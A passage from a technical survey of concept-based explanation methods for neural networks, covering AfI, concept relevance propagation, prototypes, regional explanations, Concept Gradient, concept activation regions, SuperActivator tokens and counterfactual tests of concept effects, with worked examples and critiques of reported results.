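3. Add up these values within each feature map and use the totals as weights to combine the maps into a detector for the class.
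4. Score a concept by how well the detector's output separates images of the concept from unrelated images.

Subtracting the occluders reduced the accuracy of three ImageNet networks from 81–88% to about 10%. To check the neuron scores, Wu and colleagues trained small networks to recognise a class from the output of its detector alone. They did the same with detectors built from average gradients to represent TCAV.

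| Network | Average gradients | AfI without noise and rotation | Full AfI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 83.8% | 89.0% | 98.3% |
| VGG-16 | 85.3% | 86.8% | 94.7% |

AfI's concept scores also did better than TCAV's when the researchers added image segments to a blank image, or deleted them from a photograph, in order of importance. The top five concepts were enough to recover more than 74% of the original accuracy.

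These results support AfI as a method, but they are weak evidence for the objection to summary statistics. For ResNet-50, a shared occluder was hardly better than average gradients until it also had to work under noise and rotation. The paper does not report a direct test, which would compare the shared occluder with the average of separate occluders for each image.

AfI is still subject to aggregation bias because step 2 averages over images. A neuron whose activation falls by 1 in half of the images and rises by 1 in the other half gets a score of zero.

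The hares show another problem. Suppose the occluder subtracts d₁ from the fur coefficient and d₂ from the background coefficient of both hares, and the network's answer changes when the logit falls below zero. The occluder must then satisfy

$$(1-d_1)(1-d_2)<0\quad\text{and}\quad(1+d_1)(1+d_2)<0$$

The smallest solutions have one value just above 1 and the other just below −1. If d₁ is positive, fur scores about 1, and the background's score of about −1 becomes zero. If d₂ is positive, the background scores about 1 and fur's score becomes zero. In a real network, the occluder can shift each image's activations differently, so the outcome may be less extreme.

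Wu and colleagues also accept that a class-wide explanation has to give less weight to unrepresentative images. AfI would therefore have difficulty detecting that a network recognises 5% of a class's images by a watermark.

### Grouping images by their leading concept

One can divide the class into groups and describe each separately, instead of looking for a better average. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes an early method, SpRAy, which clusters pixel attribution maps to find recurring strategies and shared spurious cues. Because the maps are pixel-based, a watermark that appears in different corners of different images could look like two strategies. This is less of a problem with concept scores.

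Fel and colleagues compute the contribution of every extracted concept to each image and group the images by the concept that contributes most. They report two numbers for each concept:

- *Prevalence* is the concept's share of first places among the images of the class.
- *Reliability* is the network's accuracy on the images in which the concept ranks first.

For lemons, the texture of the peel ranks first in 90% of the images. The concept "pile of round, yellow objects" has a reliability of only 40%. The other two concepts are the wedge shape of a cut lemon and green objects hanging on a tree.

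A *strategic cluster graph* shows the groups on a flat map. The UMAP algorithm places images with similar lists of contributions close together, and the colour of each point shows the leading concept. Images that look different can appear side by side if the network recognises them by the same concepts. The concepts also help to explain mistakes. For example, the network labelled both an orange and a cathedral roof as lemons, the orange because of its peel and the roof because of its wedge shape.

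A concept can have low reliability without causing the errors, because photographs of piled fruit may be difficult for other reasons, such as also showing oranges. The estimate can also be based on very few images. If the pile ranked first in 2% of 500 lemon photographs, the 40% reliability would mean 4 correct answers out of 10, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

Grouping by the leading concept can also separate similar images. Suppose peel and wedge shape contribute 5.0 and 4.9 to one photograph, 4.9 and 5.0 to another, and 5.0 and 0 to a third. The first two have nearly identical contributions, but the rule groups the first with the third. The map preserves more of this information than the colours do, though a user has to judge by eye where groups begin and end.

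### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed a way to compute concept contributions at every layer of a network and show where in the image they come from. It extends *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. If neuron i has activation a_i and a connection of weight w_ij to neuron j, it receives the share

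$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hj}}\,R_j$$

of neuron j's relevance R_j. For example, if two neurons supply 4 and 2 of neuron j's total input of 6, and neuron j has a relevance of 3, they receive 2 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer. For the last layer, ignoring the bias, the rule gives each neuron its activation times its weight, which is its contribution in the exact linear case.

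Concept relevance propagation (CRP) adds a filter at a chosen layer. The user keeps the relevance of one channel, which stands for a concept, and sets the rest to zero. Propagating the remaining relevance down to the pixels gives a heatmap for that concept alone, and the heatmap's values sum to the concept's relevance in the image.

The ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, is brightest at the head. CRP separates the "red spot" and "black eyes" concepts at the head from concepts for dots on the body. The most relevant concept overall is a dotted texture.

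Achtibat and colleagues work out what a channel stands for by looking at the images in which it has the most relevance, rather than those in which it is most active. A channel can be active without supporting the prediction. In one network, channels for round buttons and a channel for keyboard layouts were all active on both remote controls and laptops. The round-button channels had positive relevance for "remote control" and negative relevance for "laptop", and the keyboard channel had the reverse.

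A channel can also be a legitimate feature in some images and a shortcut in others. One channel that detected thin white strokes picked up a faint watermark in photographs of safes, whistles and mops, but whiskers in pumas and the web itself in images of the class *spiderweb*. A user could not tell from a high average relevance which of these the network had relied on.

### Class prototypes

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use relevance scores to find groups within a class. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), treats each neuron or channel as a concept and describes an image by its list of concept relevances, ν. It rescales the list so that the absolute values add up to 1, which removes differences in the size of the logit. It then models the lists for class k as a mixture of normal distributions:

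$$p^k(\nu)=\sum_i\lambda_i^k\,\mathcal N(\nu;\mu_i^k,\Sigma_i^k)$$

Each distribution represents one strategy. Its centre μ is the *prototype*, and λ is the share of the class that it covers. With a single distribution, the prototype is the class average, so adding distributions shows the separate strategies that the average combines.

When the class "carton" had one prototype, for example, its most characteristic concept was a Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. The researchers also found a cluster of training images far from the prototype, in which cats sit in cartons and the network uses cat features as evidence for "carton". When they allowed more prototypes, one represented these images. In other classes, prototypes separated polar bears on ice from polar bears in water, and revealed photographs of tigers labelled "tiger cat".

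The method can also compare a new image with its nearest prototype by subtracting one list of relevances from the other. In one flamingo photograph, water had more relevance than usual and the colour red had less. The probability p^k(ν) measures how unusual the whole combination is.

To test whether the groups are meaningful, Dreyer and colleagues took eight classes from one animal family, treated each class as a known strategy and assigned each new image to the most likely strategy. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

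| Description of the image | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept relevances (LRP) | 56% | 67% | 71% |
| Mean activations | 25% | 42% | 36% |

Relevances clearly separate the strategies better than activations do. But the network was trained to tell these eight classes apart, not to separate polar bears on ice from polar bears in water, so the accuracy could be lower for groups within one class.

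### Regional explanations

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, arrive at groups from a criticism of local Shapley values. Consider a function of independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1:

$$f(X)=\begin{cases}X_1+X_2&\text{if }X_6\le 0\\X_3+X_4&\text{if }X_6>0\end{cases}$$

For an input with X₆ = −1, the function uses only X₁ and X₂. But computing Shapley values also involves evaluating sets of features that leave out X₆, which means averaging over both rows of the formula. As a result, X₁ and X₂ get ¾x₁ and ¾x₂, while X₃ and X₄, which the function does not use for this input, get ¼x₃ and ¼x₄. If x₁ to x₄ all equal 1, X₆ gets zero, although it determines which features the function uses.

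Amoukou and Brunel prove that this can happen in any function made of linear pieces on box-shaped regions, and argue that it makes Shapley values unreliable as local explanations. They describe some of the wrongly credited features as irrelevant globally too, but they mean only that these features do not define the boundaries between regions. By their formula, a feature that the function never uses gets exactly zero credit.

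Whether the credit for X₃ is a mistake depends on what the values are meant to explain. Shapley values explain how a prediction differs from the average prediction over all inputs, and X₃ affects the prediction for half of those inputs. X₃ gets zero credit if the baseline is drawn only from inputs where X₆ is negative. The criticism is therefore strongest when a user reads the values as a list of the features the model uses for this input.

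Their method, R-LOCO, stands for "regional leave out covariates":

1. Train one model with all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For each example, record how much the error grows when each feature is missing.
3. Cluster the examples by these lists of increases.
4. Average the increases within each cluster, and use the averages as the explanation for every member.

A new input gets the explanation of the cluster whose members are closest to it. In artificial tests with known answers, the researchers checked how many of the top-ranked features were in use for the given input, excluding features such as X₆ that only select the region. LIME, one of the other methods compared, fits a linear model to the predictions around one input.

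| Method | Linear pieces | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Same method without regions | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The 41% figure for Shapley values is hard to reconcile with the function. With Shapley values of ¾x₁, ¾x₂, ¼x₃ and ¼x₄, the features in use would take about 80% of the top two places. In the test with products, a random ranking would get 50%, more than the 44% reported. R-LOCO may still be better, but probably by a smaller margin than in the table.

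On two real datasets, about diabetes and Californian house prices, the researchers set the top-ranked features to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. R-LOCO identified the most important features best on both, although another regional method was slightly better beyond the top three features on the housing data. Clustering Shapley values and averaging them within each cluster did not improve on ordinary Shapley values on the diabetes data. The test somewhat favours R-LOCO, which also scores features by loss of accuracy. All the experiments use tabular data, so it is unclear how well R-LOCO would work with concepts extracted from images.

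R-LOCO also trains a new model without the feature, rather than measuring the feature's contribution to a fixed network. The new model can use other features in its place, as can happen with refitting in ConceptSHAP, so a feature that the original model relies on can get a low score if a substitute exists.

### What the groups are based on

Clustering can separate two strategies only if the numbers that describe the images differ between the strategies. Amoukou and Brunel give an example where their method fails, the function X₂ · sign(X₁). X₂ raises the output when X₁ is positive and lowers it when X₁ is negative, but the increase in squared error is X₂² for both features in both cases, so the method cannot separate the two cases.

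They propose to add the signed change in the prediction, which here equals the output itself. This separates positive outputs from negative ones, but the regimes remain mixed if X₂ can have either sign. For example, an input with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0.5 has the same output as one with X₁ = −1 and X₂ = −0.5, so both get the same list of numbers.

The hares have the same structure. Fur and background each contribute 0.5 in both photographs, so a strategic cluster graph would put the white hare and the brown hare at the same point. PCX would not separate them either if it used these contributions. Their sensitivities, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), do separate them. But sensitivities can fail to separate images when concepts are saturated, because they can be near zero even in images whose whole scores come from different concepts. Clustering on both kinds of score would cover both cases but require twice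 as many numbers per image.

### How many groups, and would they come back?

None of these methods has a generally reliable rule for choosing the number of groups. Fel and colleagues avoid the choice by allowing one group per leading concept, but the number then depends on the size of the dictionary. Dreyer and colleagues leave the question open. In their experiments, using more prototypes made it easier to assign images to the right strategy and to detect unusual images, but the prototypes varied more when fitted to different subsets of the data.

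More prototypes also mean fewer images for each. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so a full covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images. Dreyer and colleagues warn that the covariance estimates become unstable with few images.

Amoukou and Brunel found that the number of clusters had little effect on R-LOCO's accuracy. Using k-means with 2, 4, 8 and 20 clusters, R-LOCO identified between 96% and 98% of the features correctly in the test with linear pieces. In the test with products, which has four true regions, it identified between 57% and 64%, compared with 94% when the researchers supplied the regions, so the main difficulty there was finding the right groups.

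They suggest judging a clustering by how much the feature scores vary within each cluster. This works for comparing methods that use the same number of clusters. It can't be used to choose that number, because the lowest achievable variation within clusters never rises as clusters are added. K-means also returns as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the data contain them. If the scores follow a single bell curve, k-means with two groups splits the curve in the middle and puts the centres 1.6 standard deviations apart.

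Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, propose a more explicit rule for choosing the number of clusters. They cluster the activations at several layers and describe each image by the sequence of clusters its activations fall into. They then train a simple model to predict the network's answer from this sequence, and use the smallest number of clusters beyond which the predictions hardly improve.

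They tested the method on a network that learned to tell cats from dogs using images in which most cats had a red patch and most dogs a blue one. The network was 96.5% accurate on similar images, but only 54% accurate when the patches had random colours. Almost all of 10,000 images followed one of three paths:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Almost all blue |
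| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed colours |

The paths reveal the shortcut because they follow the patches even more closely than they follow the animals. But the rule for choosing the number of clusters is less suitable for finding strategies within a class. Knowing that an image belongs with the cartons is enough to predict the answer "carton", so the rule gives no reason to put cats in cartons into a separate cluster.

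Stability figures also need careful interpretation, because researchers measure different things. Dreyer and colleagues fitted five prototypes to different subsets of a class, matched the prototypes across subsets and found average cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.96 for LRP relevances. Prototypes of one class can be similar because they share the concepts that matter in every image. For example, the prototypes (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their values for the second concept are opposite.

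Kroeger and Bindschaedler added a small amount of noise to the images and checked how many layers still assigned them to the same cluster. In a network that classifies hair colour, 96% of the assignments stayed the same. The clusters themselves stay fixed in this test, so it doesn't show whether they would reappear in new data. To check that, a user could cluster two halves of the class separately, assign a third set of images with each clustering, and count how many pairs of images are together in one but apart in the other.

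## When one concept direction does not fit every image

Concept scores are comparable across images only if the concept direction v represents the same concept in each image. If adding stripes moves the activation for one zebra image along v and the activation for another along a different direction, sensitivity to v measures the effect of stripes only in the first image.

Pahde and colleagues used pairs of images to measure a concept's true direction in each image, then averaged the cosine similarity between these directions and a fitted one. A low average can mean that the fit is poor or that the true directions differ from one another. To tell which, one can rescale the true directions to length 1 and take their mean. No fixed direction can have an average cosine greater than the length of that mean. If half of the images move along (1, 0) and half along (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5),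 and its length limits the average cosine to about 0.71.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the directions to vary. Suppose a concept adds the same vector v₁ to every activation in one layer, and let T be the function computed by the layers between it and a later layer. The concept adds one fixed vector v₂ in the later layer only if T(a + v₁) = T(a) + v₂ for every a. *Explaining Explainability* proves that a smooth T can satisfy this equation only if it is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network. Even a single neuron that outputs max(0, a) does not satisfy it, because adding 1 to the input has no effect at a = −2 but raises the output by 1 at a = 2. A concept with a single direction in one layer will therefore usually have several in the next.

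The directions can even be opposite. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network can separate tigers, zebras, lions and cows with flat boundaries without separating striped animals from plain ones in this way. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent them like this:

| Animal | Activation | Striped |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | Yes |
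| Zebra | (−1, −1) | Yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | No |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | No |

No straight line separates the striped animals from the others in this square, though a line can cut off any one corner. The difference of means gives no direction either, because both groups have a mean of (0, 0).

### Concept Gradient

*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) allows the concept to be any smooth function c(a) of the activation. In the table, c(a) = a₁a₂ works because it equals 1 for the striped animals and −1 for the others.

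The method asks how much the class score changes when the concept increases by one unit. With a single neuron, the chain rule gives the answer, which is the slope of the class score divided by the slope of the concept. With many neurons, infinitely many changes to the activation raise c by the same amount, since one could add stripes and also change something unrelated. Bai and colleagues choose the smallest change, which points along the gradient of c. A step of ∇c/‖∇c‖² raises c by one unit, to a first approximation, and changes the class score by

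$$\mathrm{CG}_k(a)=\frac{\nabla c(a)\cdot\nabla g_k(a)}{\lVert\nabla c(a)\rVert^2}$$

In the example, ∇c is (a₂, a₁), which is (1, 1) for the tiger and (−1, −1) for the zebra. If the zebra logit is −a₁ − a₂, the Concept Gradient is 1 for the zebra and −1 for the tiger, so more pronounced stripes raise the zebra logit for the zebra and lower it for the tiger. A fixed direction would give both animals the same sensitivity, because this logit is linear.

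A fixed direction is the special case in which the concept is linear too. If c(a) = v·a + b, then ∇c = v everywhere and the formula becomes v·∇g_k/‖v‖². This equals the ordinary sensitivity when v has length 1. Any other length changes its size but not its sign, so the TCAV score stays the same.

The size matters when users compare concepts. In an example from the paper, the class score is 0.1c₁ + c₂, so a unit of the second concept has ten times the effect of a unit of the first. The layer represents the concepts on different scales, with c₁ = 100a₁ and c₂ = a₂, which makes the class score 10a₁ + a₂. The sensitivities along directions of length 1 are therefore 10 and 1, which wrongly ranks the first concept above the second. The Concept Gradients are 0.1 and 1, which is the correct order. Bai and colleagues found that the choice of scaling hardly affected their results on real networks.

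### How Concept Gradient compares with TCAV

In practice, c is a second neural network. The user copies the classifier, freezes the layers up to the chosen one, and retrains the rest to predict the concept labels.

Bai and colleagues tested this on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. They ranked the attributes for each image and measured the share of the bird's labelled attributes that appeared in the top 30. A random ranking would find 27% of them. With each method at its best layer, the results were:

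| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 73.5% | 98.2% |
| ResNet50 | 61.5% | 97.8% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 97.6% |

The gap is large, but a method gets credit on this test for finding any attribute the bird has, whether or not that attribute affects the class score. All birds of a species also have the same attribute labels in this version of the dataset, so a method can do well by giving high ranks to attributes that usually go with the predicted species.

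The result also depends on the concept network's starting weights. When Bai and colleagues computed the gradients at the input pixels of Inception v3, a concept network that started from the classifier's own weights found 87% of the attributes, while one that started from general ImageNet weights found 58%. Their accuracy at predicting the concepts differed less, at 97% and 92% respectively.

An artificial test with known weights gives more direct evidence. Two concepts were sine functions of two inputs, and a network learned a weighted sum of the concepts. The mean squared error of the estimated weights was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 for fixed directions in three hidden layers. Part of this gap may come from a difference in scale, because the sensitivity along a direction of length 1 is not the effect of a one-unit change in the concept.

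Concept Gradient also shares a weakness with linear classifiers. The smallest change that raises the concept detector's output c may differ from the change that real stripes cause. In the earlier lighting example, the best detector had the direction (1, −1), although the concept affected only the first neuron. A nonlinear detector can give a similarly wrong direction, and a different one for each image.

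### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They train a classifier whose boundaries can curve, so the region for "striped" can have two separate parts, one for tigers and one for zebras. The class score, TCAR, is the share of the class's images whose activations fall inside the region.

*Concept Activation Regions* compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class's examples that show the concept according to human labels. At the penultimate layer, the correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on handwritten digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeat recordings, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. TCAR's correlations show that the regions are accurate, but the comparison is unfair to TCAV, which measures the concept's effect on the class score instead of its frequency.

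TCAR does not use the class function. In the network that sorted bars by orientation, an accurate region for "red" would give TCAR scores of about 0.5 for both classes, because about half of the bars in each are red. The scores would be the same even if the network relied on colour. TCAR therefore solves the problem of varying directions by measuring whether the layer encodes the concept in images of the class, rather than whether the network relies on it.

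### How correlated concepts leak into a direction

A direction can also be wrong because the concept images share something besides the concept. More example images reduce the random variation that Schnoor and colleagues studied, but they do not remove the correlation between the concept and that other feature.

Suppose stripes add 1 to the first neuron and grass adds 1 to the second. Grass appears in 80% of the striped images and 20% of the others, so the difference of means is (1, 0.6). Because the neurons vary independently within each group, the normal vector of a linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, is proportional to this difference with each entry divided by that neuron's variance within the groups. Grass contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the second neuron's variance and noise adds 0.04, for a total of 0.2. If the first neuron has a noise variance of 0.04, the normal vector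 is proportional to (1/0.04, 0.6/0.2) = (25, 3), or (1, 0.12). If that variance is 1, the normal vector is proportional to (1, 3).

Now suppose the class score depends only on grass, so its gradient is (0, 1). After rescaling each direction to length 1, the sensitivities to "stripes" are:

| Direction | Before rescaling | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of stripes | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0.6) | 0.51 |
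| Classifier, little noise in the first neuron | (1, 0.12) | 0.12 |
| Classifier, much noise in the first neuron | (1, 3) | 0.95 |

All three fitted directions give stripes a TCAV score of 1, although stripes have no effect. The classifier is better than the difference of means when stripes are easy to detect directly, but it relies mostly on grass when stripes are hard to detect.

The difference of means has a clear advantage only when the other variation is unrelated to the concept, as in the lighting example. Pahde and colleagues derive how far a classifier's direction tilts in that case. The concept adds 1 to the first neuron, each neuron has independent noise with variance σ², and a distractor with variance 1 acts along (sin τ, cos τ). The direction that separates the groups best is then (1, w₂), with

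$$w_2=-\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}$$

For τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, w₂ is −0.83, a tilt of 40°. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work.

They also measured how the tilt affects attempts to correct a network. They retrained the skin cancer classifiers with a penalty on sensitivity to the fitted timestamp direction, to stop the networks from using timestamps. Before the correction, 62% of the pixel relevance in VGG-16 fell on the timestamp. Retraining with directions from four kinds of linear classifier reduced this to between 54% and 60%, and retraining with the difference of means reduced it to 26%. In two other networks, no direction lowered it by more than 3 percentage points.

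We would get the correct direction for stripes, (1, 0), if we compared striped images with plain ones separately among images with grass and images without it. Schnoor and colleagues similarly made their comparisons within each species of bird. For stripes and grass, this requires images of all four combinations, which may not exist.

### Red triangles and skin lesions

*Explaining Explainability* uses Elements, a dataset of artificial images that contain several coloured and textured shapes, to study correlated concepts. When colour and shape were independent, the directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, they had a small positive similarity. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two directions were almost as similar as directions from repeated fits of the same concept.

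The researchers then scored concepts for the class "striped triangles". With independent colours, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high. The researchers consider this score misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour. The network is therefore unlikely to need red, but it could still use red as extra evidence. Doing so would cause no errors, because every red shape in this dataset is a triangle.

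Concepts that exclude each other also affect each other's directions. The direction for "red" often had a negative similarity with those for "blue" and "green", so a positive sensitivity to red may partly mean that blue lowers the class score.

Scoring correlated concepts jointly can give results that are hard to interpret and rank concepts poorly. Concept Gradient has a joint version that measures the effect of each concept with the others held fixed. Bai and colleagues give the example of a class score a₁ + a₂ with concepts c₁ = a₁ and c₂ = a₁ + 0.1a₂. Separately, the concepts score 1 and 1.09 (the paper gives 1.01). Jointly, they score −9 and 10, because the class score equals −9c₁ + 10c₂. Both pairs of scores are mathematically correct, but few people would conclude from a₁ + a₂ that c₁ counts against the class. On the bird images, the joint version placed only 31% of the labelled attributes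 in its top 30, barely more than a random ranking would.

A concept's direction depends as much on the images without the concept as on those with it. In a melanoma classifier, directions fitted against random images detected medical concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy. *Explaining Explainability* therefore used images labelled as lacking the feature, which raised the accuracy to between 60% and 75%. But the directions for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" then had a similarity of 0.11, although the concepts are opposites. The "regular" direction had zero or negative similarity with the directions for all the remaining concepts. Both vascular directions were fitted against images without vascular structures, so they probably partly represent the presence of any vascular structures, regular or irregular.

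The researchers concluded that neither set of medical concept directions could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked convincing. Many agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

### Different layers and positions

A TCAV score can change sign between layers because a direction changes its meaning from layer to layer. In one Elements network, the shape "cross" appeared to have a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the layers encoded shapes with more than 93% accuracy. In the melanoma classifier, "ruler" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in a later layer, and the accuracies of the two directions differed by less than a percentage point.

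*Explaining Explainability* uses a consistency score to measure how often the sign of a concept's influence differs between layers. The score is 1 if the sign is the same in every layer and 0 if the layers split evenly between positive and negative. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Most results were stable, but for 23% of the scores in Elements and 14% in ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign to the rest.

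A concept's position in the image matters when the layer keeps a separate set of numbers for each location. The researchers trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left" and fitted one direction to stripes on the left and another to stripes on the right. The left direction had high TCAV scores, while the right one often did not differ significantly from random directions. This difference is real, because the class depends on position. But if most concept images happen to have stripes on the left, a user would get the left direction and call it "stripes". For a photograph with a zebra on the right, the score would then mainly measure the effect of adding stripes to the empty left side.

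The paper recommends plotting the length of the direction's entries at each location, which reveals such a bias. It also recommends fitting directions in several layers and checking how similar they are to the directions for related concepts.

### The strongest tokens in a transformer

A transformer represents an image or text as a sequence of tokens, such as image patches or pieces of words, and each token has its own activation. The dot product of that activation with a concept direction measures how strongly the token expresses the concept. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that most tokens are poor evidence of whether a concept is present. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored higher than the 98th percentile of tokens from samples without it. But most images that contained the concept had at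 least one of these high-scoring tokens, which they call SuperActivators.

Their explanation involves attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Suppose a head reads a concept and writes it back along the same direction. If s_i is the concept's strength in token i, the head changes it to

$$s_i+\lambda\sum_j\alpha_{ij}s_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\propto e^{\gamma s_is_j}$$

where the weights α_ij add up to 1 for each token i. Take ten tokens, eight with strength 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. After one step, the strengths are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the two strongest tokens has grown by 39%, compared with 27% for the gap below them. Many repetitions would eventually make the strongest tokens equal in relative terms, but real networks have a limited number of layers.

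To test whether the extreme tokens are reliable, Goldberg and colleagues used them to detect concepts in images and texts. They measured F1, which is 1 for perfect detection and penalises both misses and false alarms. The alternatives included averaging over all tokens, using a summary token, and asking the model directly. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, with directions from linear classifiers, the results were:

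| Dataset | Average over tokens | Best alternative | Strongest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded. Lower thresholds admitted too many tokens from samples without the concept. But the threshold made little difference for concepts from sparse autoencoders.

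Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether an image's own tokens describe the concept better than the global direction does. They averaged the activations of the SuperActivators in each sample to get a local target. They used nine attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to find which parts of the sample made its tokens similar to the local target or to the global direction, and compared the resulting maps with regions that people had labelled. With the global direction, F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 on COCO and from 0.25 to 0.40 on PERSUADE. The local target scored at least as high with all nine methods on both datasets.

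They also added or deleted the highest-ranked tokens and measured the similarity to the target. The local target did better on this test with every method, but the test favors it because it is an average of activations from the sample itself. The sample's tokens therefore tend to resemble it more than they resemble a direction fitted to many samples.

The local target still depends on the global direction, which selects the tokens that go into the target. The comparison also leaves out samples in which the global direction selects no tokens. The maps show where a concept appears but do not measure its effect on a class score.

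### What an average over varying directions measures

With a fixed direction v, the mean sensitivity over a class is the dot product of the average gradient and v, so it measures how fast the class's average score changes when every activation moves along v. If each image has its own direction v_i, the mean of ∇g_k(a_i)·v_i no longer describes one change applied to all images.

Suppose the gradient and the concept direction are both (1, 0) in one image and both (−1, 0) in another. The sensitivity is 1 in each image, so the mean sensitivity is also 1, even though the average gradient and the average direction are both zero. If both directions represent stripes, as they did for the tiger and the zebra, then stripes raise the score in both images and the mean is informative. But if the first direction represents stripes and the second represents grass, the mean does not measure the effect of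 either concept.

The more freely the directions can vary between images, the easier it is to get a high score. For example, a user could choose each image's own gradient as its direction. If no gradient were zero, every sensitivity would then be positive and the TCAV score would be 1, whatever concept the directions were said to represent. Concept Gradient raises a similar concern, because a concept network that starts from the classifier's weights may have gradients that resemble the classifier's for reasons unrelated to the concept. A SuperActivator target also carries this risk, because averaging whole token activations includes whatever else those tokens represent.

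Concept Gradient gives the scores a common unit, the change in the class score per unit of c, but a unit of c may not represent the same amount of visible change in every image. If the output of the concept network has levelled off, its gradient is small and the formula divides by the square of a small number. Suppose the class gradient has length 1 and points the same way as ∇c. The Concept Gradient is 1 when ∇c has length 1, and 100 when it has length 0.01. One image with a score of 100 among 99 with a score of 1 raises the class mean from 1 to 1.99. Counting positive scores instead of averaging them would avoid this, but it would discard the size of the effect.

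## Tests against interventions and against people's predictions

Intervention tests change a concept in the input and compare the change in the network's output with the explanation. For example, if stripes contribute to the zebra logit, removing them from a photograph should change the output. Prediction tests give the explanation to a person or a language model and measure how well they guess the network's answers. A person who knows about the stripes should guess better.

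### The effect of changing a concept

The main intervention tests use text, in which a writer can change one concept without changing the others. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite restaurant reviews so that the opinion of only one aspect changed (food, service, ambiance or noise). In a simplified example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter gets four stars. When the review is rewritten to call the lobster terrible, it gets two.

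Write F_k(x) for the probability that a model gives class k for a text x, and x̃ for the text after concept C has changed from c to c′. The *individual causal concept effect* is

$$F_k(\tilde x)-F_k(x)$$

The *average causal concept effect*, which Goyal, Shalit and Kim introduced, is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[F_k(X)\mid do(C=c')\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[F_k(X)\mid do(C=c)\bigr]$$

The "do" means that someone sets the concept to that value, instead of selecting texts that already have it. If bad food and bad service tend to go together, selecting reviews with bad food would also select reviews with bad service. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) treats the two quantities as versions of the individual and average treatment effects of causal inference.

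Changing the sentiment about food from negative to positive raised the prediction of a language model trained to predict the number of stars by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.75. The crowdworkers' ratings rose by 1.84 for food and 0.72 for noise.

Abraham and colleagues compared several explanation methods with the individual effects. A simple baseline beat almost all of them. It finds another real review with the desired combination of opinions and takes the difference between the model's predictions for the two reviews. The methods it beat included TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which the researchers had adapted to give scores for each review. These two were at a disadvantage because they ignore the concept's new value. They give "food" the same score whether the food becomes good or the review stops mentioning it.

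One method used only global information. It estimated the effect of a given change as the difference in mean prediction between reviews with the two values, so every review got the same estimate. It did worse than methods that also used the other opinions in the review. This suggests that an average is a poor guide to individual effects, although comparing selected groups of reviews also gives a biased estimate of the average effect.

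### Counterfactual texts from a causal model

A person who edits a review changes only what seems relevant. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, instead generate texts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how concepts influence one another:

1. Write an equation for each concept that computes its value from the concepts that influence it, plus random noise.
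2. Draw the noise, compute all the values and have GPT-4o write a text that expresses them. GPT-4o also receives a template and a few facts about the author, which make the texts more varied.
3. Change one concept, keep the noise the same and recompute every concept that the change affects.
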